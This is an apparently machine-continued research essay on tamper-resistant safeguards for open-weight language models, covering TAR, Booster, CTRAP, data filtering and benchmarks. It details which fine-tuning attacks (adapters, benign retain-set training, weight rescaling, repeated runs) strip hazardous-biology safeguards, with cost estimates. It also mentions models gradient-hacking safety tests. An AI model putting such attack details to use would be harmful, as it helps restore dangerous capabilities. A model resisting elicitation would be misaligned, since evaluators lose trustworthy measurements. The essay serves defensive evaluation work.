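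Each run used a single random seed. Results for TAR varied so much between seeds that any one of these curves could be misleading, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 72. All the attacks used the same dataset and objective, and after step 1,125 they repeated the same examples in the same order. SAM-unlearning's developers designed it to remove biology knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues used it to preserve refusals, so the attack on it tested an adaptation.

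The use of adapters complicates the comparison with TAR, whose biosecurity model failed against adapters within 500 steps. A defence could fail in this experiment because it can't resist adapters, however long the attack is. The curves help distinguish this from failure caused by length. A defence that holds for a thousand steps of an adapter attack and then fails has failed because of the attack's length. Where harmfulness rose as early as it did in the undefended model, the defence offered little resistance even before the extra steps.

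According to Zloczower and colleagues, the defences failed because continued training moved the weights beyond the region, or the simulated attack, that the defender had prepared for. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't measure when the weights left that region. They also didn't test TAR, MLAC, or any defence that relies on removing information.

### Booster and CTRAP

Booster and CTRAP are the closest substitutes for TAR in this experiment because they are the only tested defences that simulate an attack and train on its outcome. Each has 12 runs, one for every combination of model and learning rate.

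All 12 Booster runs ended with a model more harmful than the one the defender released. On Llama-3.1 at the highest rate, the final score was within 0.013 of the undefended model's. As expected from the shelf example, flattening the loss at the starting point did not prevent recovery over thousands of steps.

Booster has done better against short attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings against the weakened attack they had used for TAR, which had at most 64 steps and few harmful examples. They then searched again for the most effective version of that attack. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after the attack was 0.07 with Booster and 0.56 without it. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, Booster reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. The Qwen result shows that training against one simulated step can protect a model for dozens of real ones, at least when nearly all the attacker's text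 is harmless. Booster failed against the full-strength attack, as TAR had.

In the same experiment, Hossain and colleagues tuned a version of TAR from another defence's code that simulated one step, whereas the original simulates 64. Its failure against the full-strength attack should therefore be grouped with Booster's, and is weak evidence about TAR as Tamirisa and colleagues designed it.

CTRAP's curves have to be read differently from those of the other defences, because a successful trap would let harmfulness rise while capability collapsed. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The attacker lost about an eighth of the model's measured capability and still got useful answers to harmful requests. On Llama-3.1 at the same rate, CTRAP finished in the same narrow range of harmfulness as the other five defences.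 Evidently, even if one simulated step damages capability, thousands of real steps will not necessarily damage it further.

Booster and CTRAP might have done somewhat better with more tuning. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings of the other four defences by comparing harmfulness and capability on validation data, but for these two they used the last saved version from each training run.

These results show that one-step simulations extrapolate poorly to attacks of thousands of steps, but they are much less informative about 64-step simulations. An attack of 3,375 steps is 3,375 times Booster's training horizon but only about 53 times TAR's. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that longer simulated attacks generally produced longer plateaus, so TAR could well outlast Booster under the same attack. But repeated runs of TAR had already begun to diverge at eight times its training horizon,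 so there is little reason to expect reliable resistance at 53 times.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The longest resistance on record comes from a method that simulates no attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, removing about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless.

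The attack fine-tuned these models for 10,000 steps on the WMDP project's biosecurity forget set, or about 300 million tokens including repeats. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice on all the weights and twice with adapters. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout and showed more than ten times the resistance of the best defences applied after training.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of this comparison because it is expensive and delicate to train, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to redirect its internal states on harmful text, and with a combination of circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. They consider the combination similar to TAR, except that its simulated attacker alters the model's internal states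 instead of its weights. The tenfold advantage is therefore over a method similar to TAR, and nobody has tested TAR and a filtered model against the same long attack.

To show how unusual a 10,000-step test was, O'Brien and colleagues list the longest fine-tuning attack in each of ten earlier papers. All ten papers describe attempts to recover hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion weights.

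| Longest attack | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| 8 to 20 steps | 4 |
| 398 to 500 steps | 2 |
| 1,000 to 1,570 steps | 3 |
| 3,000 steps | 1 |

The TAR paper is in the second row with 500 steps, and Qi and colleagues' retest is in the third with 1,000. The 3,000-step attack, by Łucki and colleagues, trained on a single example at each step. The list shows how long the tests ran, not how long any defence lasted. Some attacks, including several by Qi and colleagues, ran much longer than they needed to succeed. Still, four of the ten papers never went beyond 20 steps, so much of the field's experience comes from attacks shorter than the ones TAR simulates.

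### Why missing knowledge might last longer

An attacker only has to undo the suppression to recover suppressed knowledge, but has to teach the model anything that was never in its weights. Each missing fact must appear in the attacker's text or follow from something the model already knows, so the attack needs the right data as well as enough steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect good data to become harder for an attacker to obtain than enough steps.

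Their tests with harmless text support this account. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. TAR's biosecurity model also withstood training on unrelated text, but it regained most of its hazardous knowledge after training on retain-set biology text. The filtered models have not been tested against a comparable attack with harmless biology text.

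The filtered models also show how a model with little hazardous knowledge scores on WMDP. Before any attack, the strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the biology questions, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered one. Guesswork accounts for part of these scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three other models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the filtered model scored 34.7%. TAR's biosecurity model scored 28.1% on the full benchmark, well below the filtered model, which had hardly seen the hazardous text. A model that had merely lost the knowledge would probably score higher, which suggests that TAR also impairs the model's ability to answer questions of this kind.

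The advantage of filtering seems to depend on how much the attacker has to teach. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a smaller model from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the model was only slightly more resistant than its unfiltered counterpart. They suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but much less well for a tendency such as complying with harmful requests, which a model can learn to do without learning many new facts.

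A small experiment by Rosati and colleagues, in the paper on certificates, supports the same conclusion. A BERT model that had never been trained on a simple classification task learned it in about 75 steps, while a model that had learned the task and then had it removed took about 252. Obstructing learning delayed it more than missing knowledge did. The comparison is rough because the models were tiny and the untrained one was also worse at the task it was supposed to keep, but it shows that missing knowledge alone does not make learning slow.

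Rosati and colleagues also challenge the *Deep Ignorance* result. They rescaled some of the weights in the strongly filtered and unfiltered models without changing the models' outputs. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps with plain gradient descent on random batches, using three seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
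| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the whole gap in training accuracy. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it perform slightly worse on held-out data than the original filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on the hazardous text. How fast a model learns in a short attack is therefore unreliable evidence of what it knew beforehand. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once testers account for such rescaling.

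The held-out scores support a more modest conclusion, and they measure general knowledge better because a model can raise its training accuracy by memorising answers. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. The effect of rescaling also depends on the optimizer. Because 293 steps is a small part of a 10,000-step attack, the attacker's need to supply the missing facts could matter more over the full attack than the speed of the first few hundred steps. Nobody has yet repeated the full attack on a rescaled model. Rosati and colleagues say that their result limits what filtering can guarantee but does not make filtering useless.

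Filtering has a more basic weakness because a model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another language model and gave their models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking, with or without filtering, made models much worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other. But when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages, none of the defences worked, even in combination.

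## Comparing resistance across attacks of different length

The attacks described so far range from 64 to 10,000 steps, but the amount of training per step varies. Each step trains the model on one batch of text, and the batches in these tests contain 8 to 128 examples. An attack with more steps can therefore use less text than one with fewer steps.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) attacked eleven models, including the updated TAR biosecurity model, for 500 steps each with batches of 8 examples. The main tests by Tamirisa and colleagues also ran for 500 steps, but mostly with batches of 64. The table multiplies steps by batch size to give the number of examples used in each attack, counting repeats.

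| Attack | Steps | Batch size | Examples read | Distinct examples | Token limit per example | Most tokens it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, simulated | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | up to 4,096 | 256 | 1.0 million |
| TAR, typical test | 500 | 64 | 32,000 | up to 7,558 | 256 | 8.2 million |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | 500 | 8 | 4,000 | up to 4,000 | 2,048 | 8.2 million |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 512 | 13.8 million |

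(The TAR rows are for the cellular biology passages, and assume that these have the same 256-token limit as the project's other biology text.)

The 3,375-step attack has nearly seven times as many steps as TAR's typical test, but it processes fewer examples. Dahlgren and Muhamed's attack runs for almost eight times TAR's training horizon but processes slightly fewer examples than a single simulated attack.

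Ranking the attacks by token count can change their order again. The last column gives upper limits, which an attack reaches only if every example is the maximum length. One of the attacks by Dahlgren and Muhamed reuses TAR's biology passages. If each example held one passage of up to 256 tokens, the attack used at most about a million tokens, roughly as many as a simulated attack. If they packed several passages into each example, the attack could have used eight times as many.

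The learning rate also matters, and one rough way to account for it is to sum it over all the steps. If the lower of TAR's two simulated rates counts as 1, each simulated attack totals 64 or 128. A 500-step attack at a tenth of that rate totals only 50, so by this measure it is shorter than any attack the defender simulated. Yet against the TAR biosecurity model, it was far more effective than 500 steps at the full rate, so neither the number of steps nor the summed learning rate ranks these attacks by strength.

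### Which unit to use

Steps are the right unit for testing whether resistance extends past the training horizon, because the horizon is a number of steps. The comparison isolates attack length only if the longer attack keeps the optimizer, batch size and learning rate of the simulated one. A smaller batch, for example, gives a noisier gradient, so more of the attacker's movement cancels out. If examples are independent, cutting the batch from 64 to 8 makes the noise about 2.8 times as large.

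The TAR tests with different batch sizes can't show whether the number of steps or the number of examples determines when the resistance ends, because none of these attacks succeeded. Each attack used between 16,000 and 64,000 examples in total.

The number of distinct examples is a more useful measure of attack length when a defence relies on the model lacking information, because repeating the same 9,000 examples three times adds training but no new information.

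The attacker's effort is best measured in computation, which is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens processed. Token counts from different papers can't always be compared directly. Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens in the harmful answers, because only those enter the loss, but the model also processes the questions. They warn that their counts measure exposure to the training text, not total computation. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

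The computation counted for an attack should include failed attempts. An attacker who runs five seeds and keeps the best has used the computation of five attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes a similar argument about jailbreak prompts. Testers usually allow a fixed number of queries, which treats all attacks as if they required the same computation. The paper instead plots the risk of a successful attack against the computation spent. Within a single model, the computation needed for a jailbreak varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm. A fixed budget would hide that difference, and the same could happen with fine-tuning.

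### Checking whether the attack was long enough

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give wrong answers, have faced a similar problem for years. Their attacks also use repeated gradient steps, but change the input instead of the weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testers to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations and check that the curve levels off. It also suggests doubling the number of iterations. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original test was too short. According to the paper, there are few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

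TAR fails this check at 500 steps. Its loss curves were still flat at that point, but after 1,000 steps some runs had restored most of the withheld knowledge. The 500-step scores are valid for attacks of that length, but they underestimate what an attacker can do with more steps.

Passing the doubling check would be weaker evidence for TAR than for most defences, because TAR's training is meant to produce a plateau. If that plateau took 1,000 steps to cross, a tester could double the attack from 64 steps to 128, 256 and 512 without seeing any improvement. The attack would get past the plateau only at the next doubling, to 1,024. Carlini and colleagues present doubling as a useful but not sufficient test, and mention an attack that needed a million iterations.

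Another recommendation from Carlini and colleagues may suit fine-tuning better. Most image attacks limit how much the image may change. Without that limit, any attack should eventually succeed, so they recommend reporting the size of the change needed instead of the success rate. Someone who has downloaded a model can change its weights without limit, so the equivalent measure is the number of steps needed to reach a stated level of recovery. This is the hitting time that Rosati and colleagues use in their definition of a guarantee. If an attack ends before reaching that level, the tester can report only that it needed more steps than the test allowed.

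### What a test should record

A score at the end of an attack doesn't show when the safeguard failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. They measured each model at release and then every 100 steps. That separates those two cases, but TAR's training horizon of 64 steps falls between their first two measurements, so a change there would be hard to see. Zloczower and colleagues spaced their 21 measurements more closely at the start.

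Even a detailed curve from a long attack doesn't show what the best short attack could do, because an attacker who planned to stop after 100 steps would choose a different learning-rate schedule.

Results for TAR at 1,000 steps vary widely, so the tester should repeat each attack with several seeds and show the separate curves as well as their average. If five runs each collapse suddenly, but at different times between steps 500 and 1,000, the average declines gradually, unlike any of the five runs.

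The average across attacks also depends on which attacks the tester chooses. Adding another 26 attacks that left TAR's biosecurity model at 25% would lower its average from 35.2% to about 30% without making the model any safer. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing many nearly identical attacks and recommend a short list of varied ones, each tuned to the defence. Whichever attacks testers choose, they should report the worst result alongside the average.

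Testers also need to run the same attack on the same model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defence works. Zloczower and colleagues ran this comparison for all four of their models. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested three defended models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but their undefended reference is the later Llama 3.1 version. Small differences from that reference could come from the newer model rather than the defence.

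### When an attack destroys the model's general ability

Every test of a defence also has to measure general ability, and researchers disagree about how to judge a model that loses it under attack. In preliminary experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues found that models trained with many of the ordinary unlearning methods kept their general accuracy after an attack, while TAR models lost it whenever they resisted the attack. They regard this loss as a problem for the attacker.

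Dahlgren and Muhamed count it as a failure. At step *t* of an attack, they give the model a tamper resistance score:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). They then integrate the score over an attack of T steps to get the tamper resistance integral:

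TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values all lie below 1, so they are evidently the integral divided by T, which is an average over the attack. Multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another. A model with perfect safety and no capability for the first half of the attack, and the reverse for the second, would score zero.

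Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four attacks on each model, with different sources or sequences of text, and used 100 questions from each benchmark. TAR came last of the eleven models. Its score is 0.145 in their results table and 0.161 in the text, both below the next-lowest score of 0.194. TAR's average safety over the attack was very high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144.

A safety of 0.917 means that the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when random guessing would give about 25%. Its general accuracy was also below chance. The most likely reason is that the model often failed to give an answer in the required form, which the scoring program marked as wrong. Part of TAR's high safety score therefore reflects the model's inability to take the test. The standard WMDP procedure avoids such formatting failures by taking the most probable of the four letters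 as the model's answer.

Hossain and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in TAR's released weights before any attack. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses, often writing out the text of an option instead. It scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. When a language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose only to 24%, so most of the loss came from wrong answers rather than missing letters.

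The product of safety and capability also hides which of the two has failed. In these made-up cases, three very different models get almost the same score:

| State of the model | Safety | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack restored the knowledge, and the model is still capable | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| The attack wrecked the model | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| The model guesses every answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
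| The knowledge is still missing, and the model is still capable | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The first model would be useful to an attacker, but the second would not. The score also depends on what the model knew before the attack. A model that never knew much hazardous biology starts with high safety, so it can score well without resisting tampering. The two highest-ranked models, Phi-3-mini (0.358) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334), have no special defence against tampering.

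Small differences in the ranking mean little. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for the undefended Llama 3.1 model, its score changed by 0.022, which is more than the gap between it and either of the two defended models other than TAR. TAR's low capability is a much larger effect.

The disagreement about TAR comes from two aims. A collapse under attack is a success if the developer only wants to deny an attacker a useful model, but a failure if the model is also supposed to remain useful while people adapt it, because the collapse can also happen to honest users. Dahlgren and Muhamed include the second aim in their definition of tamper resistance, which requires general abilities to degrade as little as possible during fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves name better general accuracy after attacks as a goal for future work.

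Even by the more lenient standard, a collapse counts as protection only while the attacker can't repair the model. The retain-set attack by Qi and colleagues restored most of the biosecurity model's hazardous knowledge by training it on text meant to be harmless. A tester who stops when the model collapses could therefore record a success that some further training on ordinary text would undo.

### Searching for the most effective attack

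Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench, a benchmark first posted in February 2026, around an attacker who wants a model that is both harmful and capable. They tested 21 models with nine attacks, eight that change the weights and one that alters the model's internal states. For every pair of model and attack, they ran the search described earlier over 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 runs. As before, they counted only runs in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

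Without this limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It complied with harmful requests but would have been much less useful to anyone making them.

With the limit in place, every model still had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when all the weights were trainable and 0.81 with adapters.

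Hossain and colleagues included a meta-learned defence in their benchmark, testing TAR's released weights as one of the 21 models, separately from the versions they trained themselves. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, one of the few improvements from any defence. But some of that improvement may come from the damage TAR had already done to the model, since the score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is.

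The limit on lost ability doesn't remove this problem, because it is relative to each model's starting score. A tampered TAR model could stay within the limit with about 16% on MMLU-Pro, while a tampered version of the undefended model needed about 40%. Comparing both with the undefended model's original score would show more clearly what the attacker had gained.

The choice of judge also matters. When Hossain and colleagues used a smaller judge model, average harmfulness over the malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. That drop of 0.35 looks like far better protection than the worst-case drop of 0.12, but the two figures differ both in the judge and in whether they use the average or the worst case across attacks.

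A search of this kind shows how much damage an attacker can do, but not how many steps the attacker needs. Measuring that would require a separate search at each of several attack lengths, such as 64, 500 and 5,000 steps.

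## Why choosing last favours the attacker

The defender stops testing at release, and the attacker then starts searching for an attack that works. Zloczower and colleagues describe a defender who commits to fixed weights and an attacker who then inspects them and decides how long to train. They conclude that a durable defence can't rely on out-training the attacker, because the attacker can always choose a longer training horizon than the defender did.

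### Two objectives

Let S(a, θ) be the amount of hazardous ability that attack *a* recovers from weights θ. Leaving out the retain loss, the defender looks for

θ* = the θ that minimises E[S(a, θ)], with *a* drawn from the training pool P

TAR uses its tamper-resistance loss as a stand-in for S. The attacker then takes θ* as given and looks for

a* = the *a* that maximises S(a, θ*), over every attack the attacker can afford

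The defender's result is an average over P, while the attacker can choose the most effective attack from a much larger set. This is a distribution shift, a mismatch between training conditions and conditions of use. A model trained on daytime photographs may do badly at night for the same reason. The change from day to night doesn't depend on the model's weaknesses, but the attacker chooses a* because it works best against the particular weights θ*, so a good average over P puts no limit on the damage.

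In TAR's biosecurity results, 500-step versions of the simulated attacks left the model at about 25% on WMDP, but the most effective attack raised it to 68%. The published mean of 35.2% obscures that worst case, a problem Qi and colleagues warn can arise when averaging over many similar attacks. An average is a reasonable measure of protection against accidents if the attacks resemble what ordinary users do, but it is a poor measure of protection against an adversary.

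A defender could train against the worst attack in the pool instead of the average. That would stop good results on some attacks from making up for bad results on others, but the order of play would still matter. In this made-up case, each defence stops one attack and not the other:

| | Score after attack A | Score after attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 25% | 70% |
| Defence 2 | 70% | 25% |

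The attacker always gets 70% because the defender commits first. If the order were reversed, the defender could always hold the score to 25%. A defender who chose by coin toss and kept the result secret would face an average of 47.5%, but an attacker who has the weights can try both attacks. The advantage of choosing last disappears only if a single set of weights resists every attack the attacker can run.

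### Trying again

An attacker can also run the same attack more than once. If it succeeds one time in five, the chance of at least one success in five independent tries is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

and in ten tries it is 89%. Suppose that a success leaves the model at 70% on WMDP and a failure leaves it at 25%. The average score is then 34%, close to TAR's published mean, yet an attacker who keeps the best of five runs will probably have the 70% model.

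The calculation assumes that each run succeeds or fails independently. If "one in five" instead means that we are unsure whether the attack works on this model at all, repeating it does not raise the chance of success. For TAR, chance clearly affects individual runs, because changing only the seed could turn a failed 1,000-step attack into a nearly complete recovery.

A failed run leaves the downloaded original untouched, so the attacker can try again. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker needs five runs on average, and a 1,000-step attack takes about 5,000 steps in total. That increase is a real gain for the defence, but it doesn't block the attack.

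Ruling out occasional successes takes far more testing than defenders usually do. If an attacker gets five tries, the success rate per try has to be about 1% or lower to keep the chance of any success below 5%. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each of their final attacks three times. If all three runs of an attack fail, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a success.

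### The cost of simulating longer attacks

TAR runs 750 outer steps, each with a 64-step simulated attack, for a total of 48,000 simulated steps. Extending each attack to 1,000 steps would bring the total to 750,000. Each step the defender adds to the simulated attack's length requires 750 more simulated steps in total, but the attacker can match that added length by taking one more step.

A large developer could still do this much computation. With 64 passages of up to 256 tokens in each step, 750,000 steps process about 12 billion tokens. If the original training used ten trillion tokens, that is about 0.1% as many, not counting the outer-loop calculations. The developer also has to do this only once. Tamirisa and colleagues consider longer simulated attacks a beneficial trade-off, because a developer can use more computation to gain robustness. However, the steps of each simulated attack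 have to run one after another, and TAR's approximate gradient probably becomes less accurate as the attack gets longer.

Simulating more kinds of attack takes much more compute than simulating longer ones. The settings and text in the TAR tests can be combined in 864 ways. Running 125 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination, about as many simulations as each attack in a pool of six received, would take 108 million simulated steps. At the same batch size, that is up to 1.8 trillion tokens, nearly a fifth of the original training in this example. A defender might need far fewer simulations, because some resistance carries over from one attack to another, but the attacker isn't limited to those 864 combinations.

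### Rating a defence against a limited attacker

A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't defeat every attacker. People buy rated safes, for example, although the ones in Qi and colleagues' comparison have to hold out for only 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues argue that developers of model safeguards should define the attacker just as narrowly and then test thoroughly within that definition. Tamirisa and colleagues did part of this by giving 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit.

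Fifteen minutes is useful protection for a safe because a guard may arrive or the burglar may lose his nerve, but nobody interrupts an attacker who is training a downloaded model at home. Running 500 steps also takes little time. Training requires about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 500 of TAR's usual steps on an eight-billion-weight model need about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A recent data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 16 minutes, although the attacker would need several GPUs to hold everything in memory.

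The list of permitted tools is a bigger problem for TAR than the time limit, because TAR's rating would have to exclude attacks that use adapters, which many attackers would choose. A rating would still be better than a general claim of tamper resistance if it stated the allowed methods and the total computation, including failed attempts. People relying on the rating could then see that it does not cover the attack they should expect.

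### Delay, patches and unskilled attackers

Delay is valuable if it gives people time to put other protections in place. Tamirisa and colleagues make the modest claim that tamper resistance raises the initial costs for adversaries but can eventually be circumvented, and that it should supplement other measures. But the delay ends for everyone once one attacker publishes the altered weights, because people who could never have carried out the attack can then download the result. The delay that matters to the public is therefore the time until the first attacker succeeds and shares the weights, rather than the time an average attacker would take.

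Developers can also patch the gaps they find before release, as the two-stage attack on TAR showed. This is a good reason to test for longer and invite outside testers. But an attacker needs only one gap, so testers have to find nearly all of them. If a model had 20 separate weaknesses and testers had a 90% chance of finding each, they would have only a 12% chance of finding them all.

Developers can fix a weakness in most software after release by sending out an update, but nobody can update or recall every downloaded copy of a model. The developer can release a better-defended successor, but the old copies remain as useful to an attacker as before.

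Rosati and colleagues expect a costly attack to deter attackers who lack skill or money. Qi and colleagues also count safeguards that survive harmless fine-tuning as progress in its own right. TAR's WMDP score changed little after training on economics text, which is evidence of this more limited benefit.

TAR may not stop even unskilled attackers, because some of the attacks that defeat it use ordinary training methods. Adapters are a standard way to save memory, and many people routinely warm up the learning rate. A beginner following common practice could get past the defence without knowing it was there. AI coding agents can also do more and more of the engineering, so protection that depends on attackers lacking expertise is likely to weaken.

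### What an attack costs

A defence could also aim to make attacks too expensive. One rough estimate from 2026 puts the computing cost of a 10,000-step attack on a seven-billion-weight model at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues ran an attack of this length on their filtered models, using about 300 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that attack needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take nearly nine hours on the GPU assumed above and cost about $26 at $3 an hour. Older GPUs or less efficient code could easily make it several times more expensive, so $200 is plausible for one run, though on the high side.

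Breaking the safeguard may cost more than $200. The filtered models were still resistant when the attack ended, so $200 is a lower limit for that attack. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. Searching 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for each attack in their benchmark, would cost $8,000 at the same price per run. The $200 estimate also leaves out wages, the work of collecting suitable text and everything an attacker would need outside the computer.

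Other results suggest that the price could be much lower. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the strongly filtered model started at 40.8% on the WMDP biology questions and passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest of five learning rates. At the second-highest rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the attack ended at step 510. If each step cost as much as in the $200 estimate, 126 steps would cost about $2.50. This shows that the cost of breaking a filtered model depends on the attack. It does not refute the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who ran a different attack.

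The later rescaling experiments by Rosati and colleagues add to the doubt. They did not remeasure the effort needed for the full attack, but rescaling takes only one pass over some of the weights, with no extra training or data. An estimate of that effort based on the weights as released can therefore be too high.

### The retraining ceiling

No defence can make an attack cost more than training a comparable model without the safeguard, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could afford to train one.

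At the price implied by the $200 estimate, training a seven-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens would cost about $670,000. This ceiling falls as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops by a factor of 1.4 each year, roughly the effect of better hardware alone, training the model afresh would cost less than $10,000 after about 12 years. If better training methods are included and the yearly factor is 4.2, it would take about 3 years. The faster rate is uncertain, since improvements in training methods tend to come in jumps.

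Some attackers have cheaper alternatives. If another developer has released a model of similar ability without the safeguard, they can use that one. If the safeguard was to filter the training data, they may not need to repeat all of the training. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase, so an attacker who had those documents could train on them alone, for roughly 8% of the full cost if they were of average length.

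If a developer wants the safeguard to cost more than $10,000 to break for three years after release, breaking it must cost about $27,000 at release under the slower rate of decline, or about $740,000 under the faster one. The higher figure may be too pessimistic, because methods that make it cheaper to train a model from scratch don't necessarily reduce the cost of attacking a particular set of weights as much. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the $200 estimate.

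Larger models might help to close this gap. A simple way to express the effect of size is

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ

where C is the cost of breaking a model with N weights, C₀ is the cost for a reference model with N₀ weights, and *k* describes how fast the cost rises with size. If an attack needs the same number of tokens at every size, *k* is 1, because the computation per token is proportional to the number of weights. Starting from $200 at seven billion weights, the developer's target requires these values of *k*:

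| Number of weights | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |

All four values are above 1, which can hold only if larger models need more training to break, as well as more computation per token. They might need less training, because larger models often learn from fewer examples.

Researchers have measured part of this relationship for filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests a method that removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. It reports that both kinds of filtering become more effective as models grow, and that filtering withstands adversarial fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but greater effectiveness in larger models doesn't by itself give the value of *k*, which depends on how much effort it takes to restore the removed ability.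 There is less evidence for TAR, because Tamirisa and colleagues trained only eight-billion-weight models. They list the computation needed for larger ones as a limitation.

### Do resistant weights exist?

Choosing last would gain the attacker nothing if the defender could find weights that resist every attack the attacker has the resources to run. The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers whether such weights exist, though its main subject is whether a model could influence its own training so that fine-tuning fails to reveal a dangerous ability during a safety test. The post cites TAR as evidence that this would be hard. TAR's developers controlled the optimizer and the data and aimed directly for resistance, yet fine-tuning could undo the result within several hundred steps.

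The post gives two explanations. Either no weights resist fine-tuning, or such weights exist but TAR can't find them. According to the post, the first is unlikely to be proved.

Whether a model can resist tampering depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of zero steps, any model that withholds the knowledge at release counts as resistant. With enough computation to repeat the original training, no weights can resist, because the attacker can discard them and start again. There must be some largest budget in between that a useful model can withstand, and the disagreement is about how large it is. The model has to be useful because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, overwriting a model with noise would make it highly resistant but worthless.

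TAR's failures don't show that this budget is small. Its training ran for 750 outer steps, starting from a finished model and using an approximate gradient. Casper and colleagues suggest that running such training for much longer, or during the original training, might produce stronger resistance. The theoretical results on bad local minima don't settle the question either. If such minima are rare and computationally intractable to find, we would expect a search to fail even if some exist. A defender might also need only a region where the attacker's progress is slow, rather than a minimum the attacker can't escape.

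The defences that held in tests do not show that the budget is large either. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of one family of attacks, and VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low for 3,375 steps. Each result shows that certain attacks failed on certain weights, but to count as resistant here, weights have to withstand every attack within the budget.

Rescaling makes that requirement stricter, because an attacker can choose among equivalent forms of the model after release. Rosati and colleagues prove that a guarantee based on a property that rescaling doesn't change, such as the information a model holds, can be no stronger than the resistance of the model's fastest-learning form. More generally, a defender has to account for every form the attacker can easily reach. Weights that resist fine-tuning as released may therefore not meet the requirement, although nothing rules out a model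 whose reachable forms all learn slowly.

A commenter on the forum post argues against resistant weights from the conjecture that ordinary gradient training approximates Bayesian learning, in which suitable counterevidence can reverse any change of belief. The commenter presents this as an intuition, not a proof, and another reader replies that training with momentum isn't reversible in that way. Even if the conjecture is right, it implies only that a change can eventually be reversed, not how many steps that takes.

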